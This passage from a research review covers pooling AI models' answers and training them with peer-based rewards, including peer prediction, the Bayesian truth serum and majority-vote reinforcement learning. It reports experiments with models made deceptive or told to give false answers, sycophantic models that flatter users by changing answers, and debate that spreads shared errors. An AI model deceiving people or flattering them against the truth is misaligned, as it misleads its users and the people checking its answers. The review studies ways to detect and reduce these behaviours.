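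How well a vote appears to do also depends on what it is compared with. Liu mostly compares the jury with one model judging itself, while the Colombian researchers compare their vote with the best of 15 models. The table lists five tests that have percentage figures for both a vote and the best single model.

| Test | Models | Vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3 | 90.5 |
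| HumanEval+ (writing programs) | 4 | 90.9 | 93.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4 | 89.3 | 91.0 |
| UltraFeedback (choosing the better response) | 4 | 72.2 | 73.1 |
| ARMMAN (predicting who will leave a health programme) | 4 | 85.2 | 85.3 |

The HumanEval+ figures come from Liu, who counted programs as agreeing if they produced the same outputs. The last three rows come from Ai and colleagues. The best model won every time, sometimes by very little, but an organiser needs an answer key, or results from similar questions, to know which model is best.

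Pooling numerical estimates can work better, because an estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three older models to estimate people's weights, the masses of objects and the prices of products from photographs. The median of the three models' estimates was generally more accurate than any single model, while asking the same model repeatedly brought no significant benefit. For one photograph, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third too high, so the median was closer than any model's typical guess. Errors can't cancel this way when every model errs in the same direction, as Fortuna and Bertalanič's 15 models tended to on their estimation questions.

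Using models from several companies adds little variety, but mixing strong and weak models can help. Of the combinations Hossain and colleagues tried, the most accurate majority vote came from frontier judges combined with open-weight ones, which were weaker but made different mistakes.

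## What does an AI model learn when its reward comes from its peers?

An AI model whose reward depends on other models' answers, or on its own repeated attempts, mostly learns to report what it already believes. Such training can restore honesty to a model that had learned to deceive, and it can stop a model from giving in to a user who is wrong. The main experiments do not show that it corrects a false belief shared by all the peers, and rewarding the most common answer can make a popular error very hard to undo.

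Reinforcement learning changes a model, whereas pooling combines the answers of unchanged models. A developer samples the model's answers, gives each one a reward, and adjusts the model so that it gives high-reward answers more often. The reward usually comes from an answer key or people's ratings, and peer-based scoring is attractive when the developer has neither.

### Rewarding answers that help to predict other answers

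Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, turned peer prediction into a training reward. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the scorer, estimates the probability of one participant's answer twice, before and after reading another participant's answer. If Alice's answer is the one it reads and Bob's is the one it predicts, Alice's score is

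log P(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer)

Suppose the scorer gives Bob's answer a probability of 20% before reading Alice's and 50% afterwards. Alice earns ln(0.5/0.2) = +0.92. If her answer had lowered the probability to 10%, she would have earned −0.69. The method adds up these scores over all of Alice's peers and, if there are several scorers, over all scorers.

The answers in the experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning. The scorer also saw both participants' answers to three earlier questions, which provided some evidence of how the two tend to differ.

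Qiu and colleagues argue that the score favours well-informed participants, because someone who recognises a tricky question can often guess what mistake others will make. The quiz that Nora and Peter took shows that such a participant needs a way to report that guess. If players answer only "yes" or "no", and the scorer has learned how often each of them agrees with the rest, Peter earns 0.37 per question and Nora 0.12. As under correlated agreement, Nora can catch up by adding, on each myth, that most people will say the opposite, but she would earn just as much by always giving the popular answer.

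### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem extends a result by Schoenebeck and Yu. It assumes that all participants and scorers share a prior over the answers that the participants might privately reach. Under this assumption, there is an equilibrium in which each participant reports its own answer and each scorer reports its real probabilities. No other equilibrium gives a participant a higher expected score.

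In that equilibrium, Alice's expected score from Bob is the mutual information between their answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. If Alice changes her answer according to some rule, the new answer cannot reveal more about Bob's than the original did, and it reveals exactly as much if the rule is reversible, such as swapping "yes" and "no". Mutual information depends only on how the two answers are related. If Alice and Bob both learned the tongue map at school, then by the theorem they do best by honestly repeating it.

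The second theorem lets priors differ. It assumes that the participants' and scorers' priors are independent draws from one population, and it uses a variant of the score that averages the scorers' probabilities before taking logarithms. With n participants and m scorers, honesty is almost an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain more than ε by lying, with probability 1 − δ if

m, n ≥ (16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

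I₀ limits how much one answer can change the probability of another, L₀ limits how far two priors can differ (both on a logarithmic scale), and |A| is the number of possible answers. Suppose I₀ and L₀ are both 1, which allows differences of a factor of about 2.7. For a question with four options, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 5%, the formula gives about 1,500 participants and as many scorers. For free-form answers of up to about a thousand characters, it gives 1.6 million of each. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. The method has worked with far smaller groups, though the theorem cannot explain why.

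A large and varied pool makes it hard for a model to tailor a lie to a few known peers. But it does not protect against a misconception that is common in the population the peers are drawn from, because a larger sample will contain more models that hold it.

### Restoring a model's honesty

To test the score as a reward, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, after telling one copy to deceive. A model with 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers. Finally, they trained the model from the first step to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs.

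The damaged model recovered most of its lost accuracy. Training worked less well when the tiny model, or even a 7-billion-parameter judge, simply scored the answers out of ten.

This result is impressive for such a weak scorer, but the damaged model didn't need to learn any new facts. Three of the four participants were honest copies of the same base model, so the preferred answers usually contained knowledge that the model had reported freely before it was damaged. The same kind of training had little effect when Qiu and colleagues gave it to an undamaged Llama model, as the theorems would lead us to expect from a reward for honest reporting.

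### When does a high score go with a right answer?

Qiu and colleagues also used their scores to evaluate models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the larger models tended to score higher. The table shows how closely average scores followed average accuracy in different fields.

| Field | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
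| All science and technology | 0.66 |
| All other fields | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Each data point is one model's result in one subject, so the correlations don't separate whether better models score higher from whether models score higher in subjects that are easier for them. Comparisons between pairs of models are more reassuring, because across subjects a bigger lead in score tended to go with a bigger lead in accuracy.

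Qiu and colleagues did not establish the cause of the negative correlation for general knowledge. Popular misconceptions are one possible explanation, since general knowledge is a likely place to find them. Another is that many of the questions are easy. The score rewards an improvement in the scorer's prediction, so if a question is so easy that the scorer already gives Bob's answer a 95% probability, Alice can earn at most ln(1/0.95) = 0.05, however right she is. Subjects with many easy questions could then combine high accuracy with low scores. The general-knowledge figure probably also rests on few subjects.

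The same mechanism might explain an odd result for individual answers. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was right, using participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared peer prediction with a judge model the same size as the scorer.

| Size of scorer or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
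| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All these correlations are low partly because an answer can only be right or wrong, but that can't explain why the correlation for the largest scorer is negative. That scorer gave right answers lower scores on average than wrong ones, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable scorer is safer. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several candidate scorers on a small set of questions with known answers, which requires some ground truth.

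### When half the group deceives

Weak scorers also did better at catching deception. Judges were worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues compare the scorer to a juror. A juror who can't work out the case alone has to rely on the testimony, so a witness's honesty matters more.

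Theory doesn't fully explain the method's success. In one test with only two participants, an honest model and a deceptive copy of it, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. But by Bayes' rule, each participant's answer raises the probability of the other's by the same factor. A perfectly consistent scorer would therefore give both nearly the same score for predicting each other, so the method's success with pairs must depend partly on the scorer's imperfections.

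Qiu and colleagues came closer to testing the problem of a mistaken majority when they told one, two or three of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B to give false but convincing answers. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher once they made up half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter scorer, honest copies still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Even then, a deceptive copy would on the whole have raised its score by switching to honest answers.

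The second scorer's results are encouraging, but planted deception is only a proxy for a shared misconception. Two models that learned the same misconception will give the same wrong answer, which makes each answer easier to predict from the other and raises both scores, whereas two deceptive models may invent different falsehoods. A scorer may also detect that an argument is strained when its claim conflicts with the rest of what the model has learned, but an argument for a sincere mistake may show no such strain. The difference between planted deception and shared misconceptions may be smaller than this suggests, because copies of one model could invent the same falsehood. A direct test would use questions on which every participant sincerely holds a known misconception, and compare the score for that answer with the score for the correct one.

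### Using the truth serum against flattery

Language models often tell users what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried to reduce it by using the Bayesian truth serum as a reward. They score a group of 64 responses from one model to the same question. Each response contains an answer of "true" or "false" and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". The serum rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than the group predicted. Training then makes responses with above-average scores more likely.

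The researchers trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 800 questions, each with a user's opinion. They then gave it 100 new questions, once with an opinion and once without.

| Result on the test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes when the user gives an opinion | 23% | 4% |
| Right answers with the user's opinion | 80% | 93% |
| Right answers without it | 97% | 95% |

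The last row is the best check on whether the model learned any facts, and it shows no gain. The two extra mistakes in 100 questions could easily be chance. With the training prompt, which also asks for a prediction, accuracy without the opinion was 92% both before and after training. SmolLM3 could already answer nearly all the questions correctly, and training made it stick to those answers when the prompt included the opinion.

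Mytsyk and colleagues ran each configuration only once. On the same questions, three of the four other small models they tried gave in about as often after training as before. They also can't fully explain why training worked on SmolLM3. Rewarding only the predictions still cut the share of changed answers to 9%, even though that part of the reward doesn't depend on the answer a response gives. They suspect the extra reward for rarer answers matters most, because a related method with such a reward also worked, while two versions of another method without one did not.

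Where correct answers are available, other methods need less computing than the truth serum. Fine-tuning on labelled examples, for instance, reduced changed answers to 1% with about one-eightieth of the computing. The truth serum is therefore most useful where a developer has no labels, but there nobody can easily check whether the model's beliefs are right.

In Mytsyk and colleagues' theory, the reward is meant to make a model report the beliefs it acquired in training. They treat each response's private signal as a random draw from the model's learned distribution of answers. They prove that, in a large enough group, a response that follows the user receives a lower reward, on average across questions, than one that reports its signal. They state that their results do not address correctness, and that if a model's beliefs were wrong, the reward would preserve the error.

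Suppose 90% of the responses give the same false answer, and all the responses contain the same prediction of how common that answer is. Their prediction scores are then equal, so only the other part of the reward affects training.

| Predicted share of the false answer | Reward for the false answer | Reward for the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.25 | −1.10 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 97% | −0.07 | +1.20 |

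Training strengthens the false answer in the first row and weakens it in the last. But it also teaches the model to predict better, which moves both cases towards the middle row, where training has neither effect.

### Runs that collapsed onto one answer

The training method uses only differences within the group. When all members give the same answer and expect the others to do so, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. Training therefore does not correct a misconception that the model states every time.

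A model can also be pushed towards unanimity, as in the first row of the table above, when its answers converge faster than its predictions. In two of Mytsyk and colleagues' runs, the model ended up giving the same answer to practically every question. In the first, they dropped the reward for accurate predictions. With the training prompt, SmolLM3's accuracy on the test questions fell from 74% to 49% when the user gave an opinion, and from 94% to 49% when the user didn't. It still had a perfect score for resisting pressure, because it never changed its answer. With an ordinary prompt, it was still right 95% of the time when the user gave no opinion, but only 49% when the user did.

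The second collapse happened when another small model, Phi-3, was trained with the full reward. After 1.6 passes through the training questions, Phi-3 answered 84% of the validation questions correctly when they included the user's opinion and 88% when they didn't. After 2.2 passes, both figures were 49%. The researchers' automatic rule, which picks the version that changes its answer least often, would have chosen the collapsed model. They looked at the correct answers and selected the earlier version by hand.

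Developers could catch this kind of collapse without an answer key. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest checking the spread of answers across questions, which would reveal a model that says "true" to everything. That check would not catch a model that had settled on "true" for one myth and "false" for the next. Its answers would be as varied as those of a model that answered correctly, and it too would resist pressure from users.

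### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, has a model answer each question 64 times and treats the most common answer as correct. A response earns 1 if it gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B when Zuo and colleagues trained it on each test's questions without the answers.

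| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On the mathematics tests, the trained model beat the original model's majority vote, so it did more than copy its own early consensus. *CoRE* (2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 percentage points from majority-vote training across 42 combinations of model and test, so the improvement was not limited to one model.

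A model can improve even when the majority is often wrong, because most of the individual rewards can still be correct. Early in training on AIME, the most common answer was right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". For example, if 15 of 100 responses give the most popular wrong number, 10 give the right one, and 75 give other wrong numbers, the 15 wrongly earn a reward and the 10 wrongly miss out, but the other 75 correctly earn nothing. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so when the majority is wrong, every reward is wrong.

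The 92% figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because most of those correct rewards are zeros, which discourage various wrong answers without showing the model the right one. *TRUER* (2026) audited a small model's training on MATH-500 and found that 82% of the reward errors in the final stretch were rewards for wrong answers.

Some of the improvement may also come from the model learning to express knowledge it already had. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36% of the medium ones, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability was limiting its scores. Training raised these figures to 71% and 76%, and the model's answers became much shorter. It gained only 17 percentage points on the hardest problems, compared with 45 on the easiest.

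Once a group of responses is unanimous, the majority reward and the truth serum both give every response the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question. When responses disagree, the majority reward always favours the leading answer, whereas the truth serum favours it only if it is more common than predicted. If more than half of a model's responses gave in to a user, a majority reward would train it to give in more often, though Mytsyk and colleagues knew of no study that had used such rewards against sycophancy.

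### How popular errors become entrenched

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. It also describes a feedback loop in which rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more frequent, so it wins the next vote more easily. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, as in ordinary voting, sampling more responses doesn't correct a wrong majority. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) similarly found that rewards a model generates for itself strengthen the preferences it starts with. This helps when the model's confidence is a good guide to correctness and reinforces its errors when it isn't.

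The most direct evidence comes from *The Race Is Decided Early!*, in which Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models on multiple-choice questions, rewarding answers that matched the majority. They counted a question as decided once the model gave one option a probability of 95%. In the question sets they kept training on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions were decided, and no other option later overtook the winner. On hard questions, the winner was often wrong.

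Chance plays a part only near the start, when two answers are close. In Hwang and colleagues' simplest model, training on one answer doesn't directly affect the others. Let g be the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's initial probability and the runner-up's, η the size of each training step, and σ a measure of the accumulated random noise in the votes. For small steps and a small lead, the probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

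1 − Φ(g / (σ√η))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one of their examples, this probability is 30%. Cutting the step size to a quarter would lower it to about 15%, so more cautious training makes the initial favourite more likely to win. The formula is the same whichever of the two answers is true. In a real network, training on one answer also shifts the probabilities of others, which can give either of the leaders an advantage, but this advantage need not go to the right one.

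Training can greatly raise a model's average accuracy while entrenching some of its errors. Suppose a model has a 65% chance of answering correctly on each of 80 questions, and a 30% chance on each of another 20, where its most common answer is wrong. Its average accuracy is 58%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, average accuracy rises to 80%, but accuracy on those 20 questions falls from 30% to zero.

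Real training can do better than this, because what a model learns from one question affects its answers to others. Hwang and colleagues cite an analysis by Wilson and colleagues, which found that errors on different questions partly cancel when they pull the model in inconsistent directions. Errors that stem from one misconception would pull in the same direction, so we have less reason to expect them to cancel.

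This training also removes a sign that the model may be wrong. Before training, someone who asked the model one of those 20 questions ten times would probably get the right answer about three times, and could see that the model was unsure. After training, they would get the same wrong answer all ten times.

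## What can expose an error that every forecaster shares?

Only new information about the truth can expose an error that every forecaster shares. An organiser can get it directly by checking a few answers, and may also get it by recruiting different forecasters, if some of them have evidence that the rest lack. Statistical corrections and debate mostly use what the forecasters already believe, though they can sometimes reveal knowledge that an average or a vote would hide.

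### Checking a few answers

An organiser can expose shared misconceptions by looking up the answers to a few questions chosen at random. If 20% of a large set of questions involve a misconception that every forecaster shares, each check has an 80% chance of missing those questions. The chance that 14 checks all miss them is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%, and more checks are needed when such questions are rarer.

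| Share of questions with a myth | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Fourteen checks can distinguish two worlds that produce identical reports. In the earlier example with three forecasters, about 0.1% of unanimous answers are false in the first world and 20% in the second. If the organiser checks 14 unanimous answers, he has about a 2% chance of finding a false one in the first world and a 96% chance in the second. Checking 14 random questions would also usually put Nora ahead of Peter, because she makes no mistakes on them and he has a 96% chance of making at least one.

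Measuring the problem takes more work than detecting it. If three of the 14 checked answers are false, the share of myths in the whole set could plausibly be anything from 5% to 51%. The organiser still doesn't know which of the unchecked answers are false. Fortuna and Bertalanič used questions with known answers to fit a straight-line correction to AI models' numerical estimates. The correction removed each model's average bias but left its errors on particular questions as large as before.

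Random checks fail when the myths cluster in questions that nobody can check, which is a problem for forecasts of long-run risks. Suppose half of 1,000 questions resolve this year, the other half concern the next century, and all 200 myths are in the second half. The organiser could check all 500 questions in the first half and find none. If myths instead affect 5% of the first half and 35% of the second, 14 random checks in the first half will find no myths 49% of the time, and even checking all 500 would suggest that myths are rare.

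### Paying for checks instead of agreement

An organiser can also use checks to decide what to pay people. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, model students who grade each other's essays. A student can put effort into reading an essay carefully or, with no effort, glance at something irrelevant, such as its length. Every student sees the same length, so students who base their grades on it can match each other perfectly.

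Gao and colleagues considered methods that score students only by their reports and require no prior information about how the students' impressions are related. They proved that under any such method, there are situations in which all the students would be better off grading by the irrelevant feature than reading carefully. The proof compares a useful impression with a useless one that produces the same pattern of reports. The method has to score both the same, and the useless one takes less effort to obtain. These methods are vulnerable to shared misconceptions for the same reason, except that people who report a misconception believe it.

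Suppose a teaching assistant can grade some of the essays, and the organiser pays students for matching the assistant on those. For each unchecked essay, he could either use peer prediction or pay a fixed amount. Gao and colleagues proved that, for all the peer prediction methods of this kind that they knew of, the scheme with peer prediction needs at least as many checks as the scheme with fixed payments, even though it uses more information.

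Suppose half the essays deserve a high mark and half a low one, the assistant is always right, and careful students are right 90% of the time with independent errors. Students earn one point for each match, and half a point is subtracted on every essay to correct for chance agreement. A careful student then expects 0.4 points on a checked essay, and a lazy one expects zero. If the effort of reading an essay carefully is equivalent to losing 0.05 points, the fixed-payment scheme makes careful reading worthwhile once the assistant checks 12.5% of the essays, since 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05. Under the scheme with peer prediction, lazy students who all grade by length earn 0.5 points on each unchecked essay, while careful students expect only 0.32. The assistant must therefore check about 40% of the essays before students are better off all grading carefully than all grading by length.

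Fixed payments also remove the penalty for knowing better than the crowd. When the organiser mixed trusted reports into peer prediction, Nora's expected score was higher than Peter's only if more than 44% of comparisons used those reports. With fixed payments for unchecked answers, her expected score is higher at any rate of checking, though the two will often tie if few answers are checked.

Gao and colleagues had already used a similar system in a large class over three years and say it worked well. The main burden is the assistants' time. The scheme fails if the assistants share the students' misconception, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook, since students are then rewarded for the error. The model rules this out by assuming that trusted grades are unbiased.

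### Recruiting different forecasters

A forecaster whose mistakes differ from the group's can show the organiser which answers to check. Suppose a group always gives the popular answer to yes-or-no questions, and that answer is false 20% of the time. The organiser adds a newcomer who is right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the group's. She disagrees with the group on 80% of the questions it gets wrong and 20% of those it gets right, so the group is wrong in half of all disagreements. If the organiser checks only disagreements, five checks give at least a 95% chance of finding a group error, compared with 14 checks of randomly chosen questions. This method misses the fifth of the group's errors that the newcomer shares.

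There is modest evidence that variety lowers error correlation. Tieman and Markou found that models with dissimilar writing share fewer wrong answers. This pattern held on all ten of their question sets after they adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but the average rank correlation was only −0.22. An organiser can measure writing similarity without an answer key, which makes it a practical way to choose models. But the study only compared existing models, so it doesn't establish that making a model write differently would change its mistakes.

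A varied group of forecasters usually helps less than a fully independent one would. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron and colleagues found that combining models made them fail together less often, but reliability improved less than half as much as independence would predict. The benefit depended heavily on which models they combined. It can also depend on the task. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), correlations between the scores of models from different companies ranged from −0.45 on a molecule task to +0.50 on a route-planning task.

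Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error of their estimates by 6.6%, compared with teams of copies of one model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model. Making each model's answers more random changed a team's error by at most about 1%.

An organiser who knows some of the answers can look directly for forecasters whose errors are independent. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) examined the weights that a trained formula assigned to 15 models' forecasts. Models whose errors were less correlated with the others' tended to have larger weights (a rank correlation of 0.48), while accuracy was almost unrelated to weight (−0.08). However, the comparison ignored the sign of the weights, so a model could rank highly because it had a large negative weight, which means its forecasts counted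 as evidence for the opposite answer.

None of these studies isolates whether variety in training data, methods or evidence matters most. For a misconception, the case for different evidence is the clearest. A physiologist who has tested people's tongues can contradict the tongue map, whereas someone who learned it from a different schoolbook probably can't. Seeking variety may mean including weaker forecasters, and the organiser has to measure correlations again whenever a developer updates a model. Variety also won't expose an error in a source that every forecaster still depends on. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the example of AI models that review software against a written specification. If the specification is wrong, adding reviewers won't reveal it.

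### Correcting for shared information

An average can overcount evidence that forecasters share. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, designed a correction called pivoting. Each forecaster gives her own estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's. In the simplest version, the organiser moves the average estimate away from the average prediction by the gap between them.

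Suppose a disease will kill 400,000 people. Every forecaster has read a public report that contains an estimate of 300,000, and each also has private evidence, which averages 400,000 across the group. They give the two sources equal weight, so their average estimate is 350,000. When a forecaster predicts the others' estimates, she knows that they have read the report, and she expects their private evidence to centre on her own best estimate. The average prediction is therefore halfway between 300,000 and 350,000, or 325,000. Pivoting adds the difference between the average estimate and the average prediction, 25,000, to the average estimate, which raises it to 375,000.

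*Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) doubles the shift, which happens to give exactly 400,000 here. Rilling proved that, in a large crowd that fits the model, the doubled shift is the largest that never does worse on average than leaving the estimate unchanged. This holds however many people have private evidence and however much weight they give it.

Suppose a share p of the crowd has private evidence and gives it weight w. In a large crowd, the gap between the average estimate and the average prediction is

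pw(1 − pw) × (average private evidence − shared evidence)

This formula does not include the true value. Pivoting moves the estimate towards the private evidence, which helps under the model's assumption that private evidence is right on average. If everyone's private evidence comes from hospitals that undercount deaths, and it also averages 300,000, the estimates and predictions will both be 300,000 and pivoting will change nothing. The same happens if nobody has private evidence. Pivoting can therefore correct a misleading public report, but not a bias that affects all the evidence.

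In Palley and Soll's own experiment, pivoting did not eliminate a shared bias. Participants saw some flips of a coin and estimated its chance of landing heads. Both their estimates and their predictions of other people's estimates leaned towards 50%, probably because people expect coins to be fair. Pivoting tended to help most when the coin was nearly fair and least when it was heavily biased.

Rilling tested the doubled shift on 12 sets of human estimates, and it beat the plain average on all of them. When people estimated the calories in pictures of food, it cut the typical error from 419 to 382. Even the best possible multiplier, which he could calculate only by using the correct answers, left a typical error of 353, so a single pivot could not have removed most of the error. The method requires one extra question per person, and it performed poorly in crowds of about five.

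The surrogate scoring rules of Liu and colleagues correct for a peer's estimated error rate. In the quiz that estimate is 10%, but checks could reveal that an average peer is wrong 26% of the time. The corrected score would then be 1.54 for a match and −0.54 for a mismatch. Nora would average 1.00, which is her true accuracy, but Peter would average 1.33, which is impossible as an accuracy. The correction works for Nora because she makes no errors. Peter's errors coincide with the peer's, so the organiser would also need to know how often the two are wrong together.

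### Letting the forecasters argue

Debate can add information when people hold different pieces of evidence, as the two engineers with the broken machine did. But when most members of a group make the same mistake, discussion can spread it. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) gave groups of open-weight AI models multiple-choice questions. Each model answered, saw how many of its peers had chosen each option, and had three chances to revise.

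On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, when most models in a group started with the right answer, the group reached a correct consensus on 71–100% of questions, depending on the run, compared with only 0–32% when most started with a wrong one. Increasing the group from six models to 24 made no difference. A mixed group scored 60–66%, below its best member's 71–77%. Correct minorities lost to the majority at least 71% of the time, though each run had only 5 to 21 such cases.

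In Hu's simplified model of these groups, the share of members who must be right at the start for the group to recover is

μr / (1 + μr)

Here μ is the share of mistaken members who choose the same wrong option, and r is their average confidence divided by that of the members who are right. Hu measured μ at about 0.61 and r at about 0.95, which gives a threshold of 37%. If all the mistaken members share one error and are as confident as the members who are right, the threshold rises to 50%, so it takes more people to overturn a shared misconception than the same number of scattered mistakes.

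A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so blocking only the harmful revisions requires identifying which original answers were right. Hu tested signals for this, such as a model's stated confidence and its internal activity. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six families of models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a simulation, a filter needed a score of about 0.96 to prevent most of the false consensus.

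Hu concludes that groups need new information before they revise, but the experiments support this only indirectly. Models abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimously wrong as when the peers' answers were mixed, so disagreement among peers helped somewhat. Hu also recommends retrieved evidence and outside verifiers, but leaves tests with tools or retrieval to future work. The models saw only each other's choices, and sometimes confidence, so the study tests conformity more than the effect of arguments.

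In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had groups of three copies of an open-weight model debate after one, two or all three copies had read the same false passage. With one misinformed copy, debate was never significantly better than a simple vote among copies that had read the same material. With two or three, it was often better, by up to 24 percentage points when the debate also ended in a vote. But when all three had read the passage, debate still scored 16 to 45 points below a single copy that hadn't.

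The partial recovery is compatible with Hu's results. Becker and colleagues gave the models false passages, but the models often already had the correct information from training, and debate may have helped them recover some of it. A model that learned the error in training has no such information to recover. The same limit probably applies to the remedy in the study that used the least compute, a sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three copies had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy under voting by up to 18 points, and it did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. Adding a model that listed unsupported claims before the vote never helped. Debates used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for simple votes.

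Debate can also make a shared error look more trustworthy, because it can narrow the spread of estimates and an organiser could mistake that for accuracy. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, three rounds of debate among copies of a model reduced the spread of their estimates by 93% but their shared error by less than 1%. Models that revised their estimates on their own improved at least as much.

### Checking a group that keeps copying itself

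A correct answer may not survive in a group whose members keep copying each other. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, calculated how many checks such a group needs. In the model, a shared record of one fact has 16 slots, 14 of them wrong. An ordinary update fills a random slot with the majority answer from three randomly drawn slots. A check fills a random slot with the truth.

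The group tends to drift towards the truth once fewer than half of the slots are wrong. If N is the number of slots, x the share that are wrong at the start and b the share at the tipping point, uninterrupted checks reach the tipping point on average after

N × ln(x / b)

checks. Here that is 16 × ln(0.875 / 0.5), or about nine. (Six successful corrections would be enough, but some checks land on slots that are already right.) Stopping at nine is risky, because the group then has only a 52% chance of ending with the right answer. It takes 23 checks to raise that chance to 95%. The safety margin matters less in large groups. With 4,096 slots, the average requirement is 2,293 checks and the 95% requirement is 2,456.

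The timing of checks also affects how many errors remain. Gupta compared three ways of using 12 checks among 128 updates. When all the checks came first, an average of 30% of the slots were wrong at the end. When they all came last, 46% were wrong, but errors could spread again in a group left in that state. When they were spread evenly, 69% were wrong, because the wrong majority kept overwriting the corrections. In a very large group, steady checking can dislodge an established false majority only if more than one update in nine is a check, and 12 in 128 is slightly below that.

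A test with two older language models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, did not settle whether early checks are better in practice. With mini, an average of 34% of the slots were wrong after early checks and 60% after evenly spaced ones. With nano, the averages were 51% and 42%. Each model had only 18 tasks, and all the differences from even spacing could have been due to chance. Nano also didn't follow majorities closely enough for the theory to apply to it.

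An organiser often has options that take less work than random checks. He can correct the whole record with certainty by checking each of the 16 slots once, instead of making 23 random checks. If he can write to every slot at once, he needs to look up the truth only once. Either method corrects only that one fact and requires a source that doesn't share the group's mistake.
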